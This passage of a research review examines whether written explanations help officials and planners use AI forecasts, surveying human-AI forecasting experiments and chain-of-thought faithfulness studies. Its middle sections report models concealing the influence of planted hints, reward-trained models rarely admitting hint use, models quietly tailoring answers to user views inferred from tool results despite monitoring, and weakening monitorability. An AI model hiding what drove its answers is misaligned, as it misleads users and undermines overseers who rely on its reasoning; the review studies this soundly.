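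Forecasts are a difficult case for the hypothesis, because no explanation can verify an event that hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. An official can still check parts of a forecast: whether the May inflation figure is current, whether a cited article supports the claim, and whether the probabilities of the steps multiply to the stated overall probability. These checks can catch a forecast that is wrong because of a bad input, but not one that gives accurate facts the wrong weight. If officials behave like the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most will never open the link to the statistics office, so the system would do better to print the latest official figure next to the one it used.

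## Explanations in forecasting work

Most of the experiments so far used questions that somebody could already answer. In a smaller group of studies, people predicted prices, sales or political events with a system's help. Only some of these studies varied the explanation alone, so the group as a whole shows more about how people use forecasts than about what explanations add.

### A good assistant and an overconfident one

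In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of December. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster by starting from similar past cases and giving arguments for and against its estimate. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

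Compared with the control group, people's average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The table below shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it for a forecast directly, and the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

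| Question | Good assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | People, control | People, good assistant | People, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
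| New AI research papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The overconfident assistant's forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions, but its users did better than the good assistant's users on three of them. The overconfident assistant's users seem to have recognised its bad advice and ignored it.

The bitcoin question explains part of this. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its total computing power, but many people may have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher with the overconfident assistant, which happened to bring people closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave out the question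 only after seeing the results, and they say the finding needs replication.

Even a 29% improvement doesn't show that people filtered out the bad advice, because bad advice can still be more accurate than an uninformed guess. Suppose the transport index will end the year at 16,000. Someone who confuses it with the better-known Dow Jones index might guess 35,000. If they then copy a forecast that is 13% too high, their error falls from 19,000 to about 2,100, even though they haven't judged the advice at all.

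The medians, which a few wild guesses hardly affect, suggest that people did absorb some of the bad advice. Without the bitcoin question, the median error averaged 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. With the bitcoin question included, the group with the overconfident assistant had the lowest error on this measure too. So the overconfident assistant may have lowered the average error by preventing absurd guesses while making typical forecasts worse. An official who already knows roughly what the figure is would benefit little and could still end up with a worse forecast.

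The experiment can't directly measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, because each person had one assistant throughout and the researchers didn't record a first estimate. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that having either assistant was better than having none.

### Stronger models and live questions

GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in that experiment, and its training data ended seven months earlier. Experiments with newer models are still scarce. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team of three people worked on ten questions, but members entered their own forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and the others each had one of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini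 3 Pro.

Ming afterwards sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it:

| Group | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Everyone with AI | 42 | 0.136 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
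| Market price | – | 0.035 |

On average, access to AI barely improved people's forecasts. People with a model scored 0.136, while the models alone scored 0.055 (lower is better). Even the people who supposedly adopted the AI's answers did much worse than the AI, so they can't have copied its forecasts very closely.

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model did slightly better than the best models and about as well as the market. They also scored much higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility and curiosity. Ming didn't assign how people used the model, so the pilot can't show that others would forecast as well by using it the same way.

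The people who checked a guess against the AI would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. Ming thinks they used the model to reinforce what they already believed. Making an estimate first may therefore not protect people from bad forecasts, but nine people from a handful of teams are weak evidence.

A separate pool of 30 people used a small model that Ming had retrained to prompt their reasoning and withhold answers. People who would otherwise have relied on the AI's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction 1 or 2 out of 10. Hiding forecasts so that people think for themselves makes their predictions less accurate when the hidden forecasts are much better than theirs.

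*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and weren't allowed to talk to anyone. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that discussion lowered forecasts by about $2.20 on average and made them more accurate, while ChatGPT raised them by about $5.11 and made them less accurate.

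Everyone forecast the price of the same share, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia happened to do. If its shares had risen more, ChatGPT might have looked like the better adviser. However, there is some independent reason to expect ChatGPT's forecasts to be too optimistic. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts overstate how much past trends in share prices will continue, and that the ranges they give are too narrow. The version of ChatGPT the executives used also had no live market data.

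Çelebi's article suggests that the detail and confidence of ChatGPT's answers impressed many of the executives. That would fit the laboratory results on persuasive explanations, but this experiment didn't compare detailed answers with plain ones.

### Staff who overruled the formula they understood

Professionals with strong views of their own may instead argue with the reasons they are given. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company whose employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

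For half of the decisions, staff received a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that they couldn't easily interpret, which used 16 weeks of data and other information, such as promotions and holidays. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted the model's recommendations more often than the formula's. Overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

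DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees to find out why, and called one of the causes "overconfident troubleshooting". When the formula recommended something surprising, staff invented an explanation of how the sales figures had produced it. They overruled the formula because they overestimated how well they understood it. The opaque model gave them much less to question.

Staff also knew that respected coworkers had helped to develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues think this made them more willing to accept its advice, and attribute the result to both causes together. The experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to interpretability alone.

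The formula and the model also used different information. Someone who knows that a three-week average leaves out next week's holiday has a good reason to doubt it. In business forecasting generally, large adjustments often improve a forecast, because people usually make them for a special event that the statistics don't include. Small adjustments are more likely to be pointless or harmful.

The staff at Tapestry rejected more of the "interpretable" formula's advice, but they did not become better at picking out the bad advice. The formula was "interpretable" because staff knew the rule, not because anyone had written reasons for each recommendation. If an AI system gave a written rationale, people might overrule it in the same way, or they might be persuaded, as people are by explanations in the laboratory.

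Another fashion chain, Zara, had a similar problem with managers who overrode recommended prices in clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied when managers did this in *Believing in Analytics*. According to IESE Business School's summary of the research, most managers overrode the system more when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara got managers to follow the system more, without having to explain each price, by giving them clearer feedback on their actual revenue. This worked especially well for those who had overridden the system most.

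### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

At Tapestry, the two systems gave different recommendations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing the same predictions to everyone who had a model's help. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments, most with help from a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

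People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model during the first experiment, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw a complicated model with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

One test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The simple formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the formula could have used it to spot the mistake, but those who saw a formula corrected the prediction less than those who didn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

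Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people made larger corrections, and showing them the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse.

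The difference also disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they knew that a model would help them. Estimating first may have made them look at each apartment more carefully. This result is more encouraging than Ming's result for people who checked their guesses against an AI, and it comes from about 1,000 people instead of nine. But estimating first didn't make people who saw the simple formula give more weight to the model's advice.

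A forecasting system could give a similar warning when a question is unlike the ones in its scored record, such as the first election under new voting rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. Detecting them will be harder than in the experiment, where the researchers had designed the strange apartment themselves and knew when to show the warning.

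### Longer and more confident explanations

Researchers tested written explanations of forecasts long before language models could produce them. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (a decision support system), gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 charts of what they said were real share prices. Each chart came with a forecast for the next week, a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, and an explanation. Some students got explanations of about one line and others got four or five lines, worded either confidently ("definitely") or tentatively ("probably"). Students could then change the forecast, the range or both.

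| Explanation | Forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in the width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Length and tone had no significant effect on how often or how far students changed the forecasts. The combination of the two had a small effect on changes to the ranges, which were smallest after long, confident explanations. Gönül and colleagues emphasise this in their abstract, but they conclude in the results that the experiment supported neither of their hypotheses, that long explanations persuade more than short ones and that confident explanations persuade more than tentative ones. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the 28 students they describe in the long, confident group would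 have seen 840 forecasts in total, but they report 900 in the results.

Longer explanations didn't seem more helpful either, which is surprising given how much raters in the geopolitical tournament liked long rationales. Having an explanation at all may matter more than its length. Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted a system's forecasts more often when the forecasts came with an explanation, whether it covered the forecasting method or what the forecast meant.

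Students' opinions of the explanations were much more strongly related to how often they changed the forecasts. In one class, 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was. They changed 27% of the forecasts whose explanations they found helpful and 55% of those whose explanations they found misleading. Their final forecasts were off by an average of 16% when they found the explanation helpful and 27% when they found it misleading.

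Gönül and colleagues conclude that an explanation's "information value" makes it persuasive, but the explanations in their study couldn't contain any real information about the next price. The researchers had generated the prices from a trend and random noise, then invented stories to go with them, about things like government subsidies. Students who already liked a forecast may have judged its explanation more favorably, and their own forecasts were probably more accurate because they kept the system's number.

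### Planners and officials since 2025

There is little published evidence on whether explanations help officials, analysts or planners use AI forecasts better. Most publications on the subject since 2025 describe tools and plans.

Microsoft uses a language model to compare successive versions of its demand plan for computer hardware. The system emails planners a list of the changes, explains them and points out possible errors. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), this work used to take several days and often involved data scientists and engineers, but planners can now do it themselves. The time saved isn't evidence that they catch more mistakes. An explanation of why a plan changed is also easier to check than a rationale for a forecast, because both versions of the plan already exist.

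*Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025) describes a more ambitious system for a large manufacturer. One AI agent explains the forecasts' errors to data scientists, and another turns the forecasts into risks, opportunities and suggested actions for managers. Explanations for business users are still a goal for the next version of the retail forecasting system in *TimeHF 2.0* (2026). The paper argues that researchers will have to test these explanations for more than fluency, including whether they match the evidence and whether people can use them.

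It also points out that an explanation of a revised forecast describes only how the model responded. Suppose a planner adds a promotion to the system's inputs and the forecast rises by 1,000 units. The explanation can correctly attribute the rise to the promotion, but that doesn't show that running the promotion would sell 1,000 more units. A manager deciding whether to pay for it needs separate evidence of its effect.

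*When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) argues that a better prediction is useful to a business only if it changes a decision and its consequences. Retailers could apply the same test to explanations fairly easily. They could show reasons with a random half of their weekly forecasts, record every change planners make, and compare both the original and the changed forecasts with sales a few weeks later. This would show whether reasons help planners override the right forecasts, and whether shops run out of stock less often as a result. A foreign ministry would have to wait much longer to collect as many outcomes.

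## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the forecast?

If a planner is told that next week's promotion raised a sales forecast, and the promotion is then cancelled, the planner can lower the forecast. This only works if the promotion did raise the forecast, and a system can list drivers that had no effect on its number.

### Rules for the number, a language model for the story

WorldMonitor, a website that tracks conflicts, markets and shipping, publishes automated forecasts with a probability and a written scenario. Its documentation explains that fixed rules set the probability and a language model writes the text around it. For a conflict zone, the rules mostly count violent events in a database. Ten events give a probability of 35%, which rises to 85% at 100 events, and a jump in a separate risk score adds another 8 points. (Two other inputs can affect some forecasts: the price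 of a matching prediction market and, for certain market and supply-chain questions, signals that a language model extracts from the news.)

Suppose the rules give a 60% chance of more fighting in a border region, and the scenario describes failed peace talks and an aggressive new general. Neither the talks nor the general affected the forecast. If the talks had succeeded but the event count had stayed the same, the forecast would still have been 60%. A faithful explanation would cite only the event count.

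An official could still use the scenario to learn who is fighting, find reports they haven't read, or see how the conflict might develop. But it can't show them why the forecast is 60% instead of 40%, or how far the number should move if the story about the general turns out to be false.

Such a narrative could also mislead the official who has heard that a board member opposes a rate cut. If the narrative mentions the board member but the rules never used that news, the official will wrongly keep the estimate at 70% instead of lowering it to about 44%.

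WorldMonitor publishes its rules for making forecasts and acknowledges that it has no scored record. It has been auditing its record since October 2026 and is withholding scores until it has at least 30 separate forecasts, including at least five that came true and five that didn't. For now, the published rules are the best guide to what its percentages mean.

### Working text, summaries and later accounts

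When a language model makes the forecast itself, users may see its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering), a summary of that text, or an account written afterwards. The chain of thought could have influenced the forecast, whereas an account written afterwards could not, although it may still describe the process correctly.

Many users never see the working text. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, a different model summarizes the thinking, and the model that did the thinking doesn't see the summary. Anthropic says that Claude 5 and later models hide the thinking by default and show a summary to developers who ask for one. People can't easily tell from the text which kind of account they are reading. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment found an explanation written afterwards more helpful than the working text for understanding how the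 AI had reached its answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a simple case of a model giving a false account of its reasoning. Researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a shortcut like a lookup table, which added "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the shortcut.

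Barez and colleagues require that the answer depend on the steps a faithful explanation states, and that the explanation leave out nothing important. It doesn't have to include every internal calculation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, though they admit that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

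The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (as reported by Young, 2026, in *Lie to Me*). Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young used an AI judge to decide whether the working text showed that the model had relied on the hint, and a cruder keyword count to compare the working text with the final answer that a user would see.

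| Model | Working text acknowledges the hint (judge) | Keywords in the working text | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 87.5% | 28.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost twice as high as in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed since then. A rate from one hint test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

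The last column matters most to someone who sees only the final answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful working text, but its answers almost never mentioned the hint. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt was to select one option, so there was little reason for the answers to include anything else. A forecasting system that has to give reasons might disclose more.

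How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of hints from supposedly stolen answer keys, but only 54% of hints from an expert and 36% of hints that the model had given the same answer before. The last figure suggests that a system shown its own forecast from yesterday may often fail to mention that forecast's influence.

### Hints that arrive through a search

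Forecasting systems get much of their information from searches and documents, but most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints in both places. They gave 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest available, questions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. Each question came with signs of the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions stated the views outright, and others left the model to infer them from raw emails or browsing history.

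All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to suit the user's views when signs of those views came through a tool than when they came in a message. The models were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the views than when the views were stated outright. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

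This test may overstate how much the models concealed. Answers matched the user's views only 43–58% of the time, and because each question had two sides, some would have matched even if the model had ignored those views. In those cases the model never decided to side with the user, so it had no such decision to record. Still, an official who gives a forecasting system access to their email has reason to worry that it will lean towards what they already think without mentioning it.

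### Removing an article from a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the prompt of a small model trained for forecasting, and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

Some of the 107 are probably false alarms. Each forecast was an average of only three runs, so a shift of 5 points could be random, in which case nothing was missing from the reasoning. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by overall similarity of wording, which could miss one crucial sentence.

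The model's stated reasoning was much more likely to disclose the influence of evidence the model had been given. When Sarfati and colleagues added a false article, it swayed the forecast on 84% of the questions, and the reasoning cited the article in nearly all of those cases. It is alarming that a false article changed the forecast so often, but the citations are encouraging because an official could have looked up the source and found that it was fake.

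A larger version of the model seemed to settle on most of its answers before reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 points. But the reasons a model gives after settling on an answer can still be the real ones, just as a doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then correctly list the signs that led to the diagnosis.

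### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They found that models given more room to reason mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to notice a good argument for C, and the model might then write out that argument and choose C because of it, without mentioning the professor.

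This is a good objection to treating every omission as deception. But someone using the forecast would still want to know that the argument came up only because a professor favoured answer C. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but think that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

Models can also give different answers and different explanations each time they run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore can't show whether an explanation is faithful, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.

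Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary benchmark questions, partly by checking whether models gave the same answer to opposite questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely. An official can try something similar by asking for the chance of a rate cut and, in a new session, the chance of no cut. If the system gives 65% to both, with sensible reasons each time, something other than those reasons is affecting the numbers.

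Reading the working text may also become less useful as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models it tests before release. Such monitoring often includes reading a model's reasoning.

### Does the explanation let people predict the system?

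Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the system will do next. If the explanation for a patient's high predicted risk of heart disease is her age, a reader should be able to predict that the system will give a lower risk to a similar but younger patient.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. Other AI models tried to predict how a model would answer a second question, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it:

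score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it gains 5 of the 20 available points, for a score of 25%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two employees who might leave their company, and found scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models' explanations draw on some information about their own workings.

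However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, explaining that it shouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. By that principle, it should have stayed on course again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved, so the men died both times.

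Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ask whether people need a readable explanation at all. They trained a copy of a model to read the original's working text and predict two things: how much removing each part of the input would change the answer, and how often the original would give the same answer if it ran again. They compared it with two much stronger models that read the same text as ordinary prose. These are the rank correlations with what the original, Qwen3.5-2B, really did:

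| Reader | Effect of removing part of the input | Same answer on another run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Trained copy | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that working text contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their results for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for predicting repeated runs, where the trained copy's correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 without the working text. When the copy predicted the effect of removing part of the input, which is closer to asking what drove a forecast, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The copy could make those predictions almost as well from the question and answer alone, so the paper's claim that the working text matters substantially for both tasks is too strong. Both models are also small, and neither was making forecasts.

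For a single important forecast, an organisation could rerun the system with the evidence for one driver removed at a time. The common-cold forecast cost $8, so three runs with all the evidence and three without each of four drivers would cost $120. Removing the evidence is hard if the system searches the web, because it may find the same fact elsewhere or the fact may have been in its training data.

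A system's forecasts can be predictable without being good. For example, anyone with WorldMonitor's rules and data can work out most of its conflict forecasts exactly, but nobody yet knows how accurate those forecasts are.

### Can an unfaithful rationale still be useful?

Defenders of rationales can reply that officials care about the central bank, not what happened inside a model. The latest inflation figure cited in a rationale is right or wrong whatever role it played in the forecast. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They would keep using chains of thought for communication, and they consider some unfaithful ones useful, such as those where a model corrects its own arithmetic without saying so. But they call reasoning that hides the influence of a hint "actively misleading".

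The reply is right about individual facts but not about the overall impression they create. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of news about a rate cut. Five are each twice as likely if a cut is coming, and five are each twice as likely if it isn't, so together they leave even odds unchanged. A language model that has to write a narrative for a 70% forecast might cite four of the first kind and one of the second. An official who checks those five will find them accurate, but one who starts from even odds and weighs them correctly will arrive at 8 to 1 in favor of a cut, or 89%.

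Readers may not resist this kind of selection well. Palta and colleagues found that model-written arguments for wrong answers made those answers seem more plausible. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, so people often don't check evidence even when they can.

A rationale can't show which evidence the system looked at. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by what they mentioned, such as injuries or betting odds, but warns that a mention doesn't show that the fact is correct or that it influenced the forecast. Search logs are better evidence of what a system looked at. When models were allowed to search, the logs showed a search for 84.5% of forecasts overall, but for only 48.4% of one model's forecasts.

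A system could avoid much of the selection problem by collecting evidence on both sides before it produces a number, and showing the official all of it. If a language model writes the narrative after the forecast is made, the system should disclose this in a label next to the forecast, because few officials will read the documentation.

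## Can a system say what would change its forecast?

Rerunning a forecast with one piece of evidence removed shows how much that evidence affected it. An official also needs indicators, which are future events that would change the forecast. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance of a strike at a port and adds that the forecast would rise to 50% if the union ordered a ballot. A shipping company then knows what to watch for, and the system's statement is on record before anyone knows the outcome. If the union orders a ballot and the forecast stays at 20%, either the earlier statement or the new forecast is wrong.

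This makes indicators the easiest disclosure to test. Drivers such as "poor relations at the port" and statements of confidence are hard to grade, but an indicator comes with a date and a number, and some checks can be done before the date. ICD 203 requires indicators, but forecasters in the geopolitical tournament who named them were no more accurate than those who didn't, so the reason to ask for indicators is what people can do with them.

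### How far an indicator should move a forecast

Suppose the union has an 80% chance of ordering a ballot this month if a strike is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 such cases, 20 end in a strike, and a ballot comes first in 16 of them. The union also orders a ballot in 16 of the 80 cases that don't end in a strike. Half of the 32 cases with a ballot therefore end in a strike, so the forecast should rise to 50% if the union orders one. Only 4 of the 68 cases without a ballot end in a strike, so the forecast should fall to about 6% if it doesn't.

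Working with odds gives the same answers. The odds start at 1 to 4, and a ballot multiplies them by four, while the absence of one divides them by four. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system based on this rule.

The table compares three possible indicators for the same 20% forecast. The last column gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) once the official knows whether the indicator appeared. Without an indicator, the expected score is 0.160.

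| Indicator | Chance if a strike is coming | Chance if not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The union orders a ballot | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 0.118 |
| The union complains about pay | 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% | 0.159 |
| The port tells customers to use other harbours | 10% | 0.1% | 96% | 18% | 0.148 |

The complaint is nearly useless, because unions complain about pay anyway. The port's warning is close to proof, but it appears only about 2% of the time, so an official who watches only for that will usually learn very little.

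The absence of an indicator should also count before the deadline. If a ballot is equally likely in each of four weeks, the forecast should fall from 20% to 17% after the first week without a ballot, then to 14%, 11% and finally 6%. A system that stays at 20% all month and then drops to 6% has updated too late.

### Checking a list of indicators

The union orders a ballot in 32 cases out of 100, so the average forecast at the end of the month is:

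0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%

This is no coincidence. If the system expected its forecast to be higher next month on average, it should raise the forecast today.

Anyone can use this rule to check a list of indicators if the system also gives the chance that each one will appear. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of a rate cut, and would lower it to 55% after a strong jobs report or raise it to 75% after any other report. Those numbers are consistent only if the chance of a strong report is 25%. If the system elsewhere puts that chance at 50%, its updated forecasts average 65% instead of 70%, so at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

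A list of five developments that would raise the forecast is incomplete unless it also gives the lower forecast that applies if none of them happens. The invented indicators for the common-cold forecast of 7% omit a different case. A successful large trial by 2032 would raise the forecast to 16%, and the absence of any large trial by 2033 would lower it to 1%, but there is no forecast for when trials are under way without a good result yet. If the chances of these three cases are 30%, 50% and 20%, the forecast in the missing case has to be 8.5% for the weighted average to be 7%.

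A language model that writes the whole list in one answer can pick numbers with the right average. Asking for each number in a separate session is a harder test.

### Rerunning the forecast with the news added

The averages can be right even if the system wouldn't react to a ballot. To test its reaction, someone can start a new session, give the system the same question and evidence plus a statement that the union ordered a ballot yesterday, and compare the new forecast with the 50% it predicted for that case. They can then repeat the test with a statement that a month has passed without a ballot. Each test needs a new session because a system that can see its earlier prediction may just repeat it.

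The tester also has to switch off web search or fix the search results in advance. Otherwise the system may look for the ballot and find that it never happened. Since forecasts vary between runs, one rerun isn't enough. If single runs typically vary by 5 percentage points, the difference between the averages of five runs before and five runs after has a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to check a predicted rise of 30 points but not one of 3.

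If the reruns average 24% instead of 50%, the company is watching for something that hardly affects the forecast. The test can't show whether 24% or 50% is the right forecast after a ballot. To find out, someone has to collect many indicators that did appear and count how often the forecast events followed.

### Can models locate their own thresholds?

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of seven language models, using yes/no predictions instead of probabilities. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers then asked each model to change the facts so that it would have given the opposite answer. The reply is called a counterfactual explanation, such as "If the patient's blood pressure were 110, I would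 have predicted low risk."

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find exactly where its answer flipped.

| Request | Answer really flipped (income task) | Model found the smallest change that works (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the facts | 97% | 3% |
| Make the smallest change that works | 36% | 15% |

When the models weren't told to keep changes small, they changed far more than they needed to. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. A forecasting system that did the same might say that a rate cut becomes unlikely if inflation triples, which is true but doesn't help anyone interpret next month's figure. When the models were told to keep the change small, they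 usually changed too little to alter the answer.

When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times, 91% of one model's failed explanations failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Difficulty measuring the size of a change doesn't explain them all either, because the reasoning models did that almost perfectly. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found that the model never tried to predict its own answers in them. Telling it to make such predictions raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

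The scoring is stricter than an official would need. A change that just misses the threshold counts as a complete failure, but an official could accept a forecast that fell to 58% when the system had predicted 55%. The models are also old, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that newer models' explanations help predict their answers to similar questions. Still, these tasks had only two to four facts each, and a real forecast has many more.

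### Do related forecasts fit together?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' forecasts follow ten rules of probability, including the averaging rule for indicators. They took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, generated related questions, and asked the model each one separately.

The test measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out no more than $1. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving the two parties 50% and 60%.

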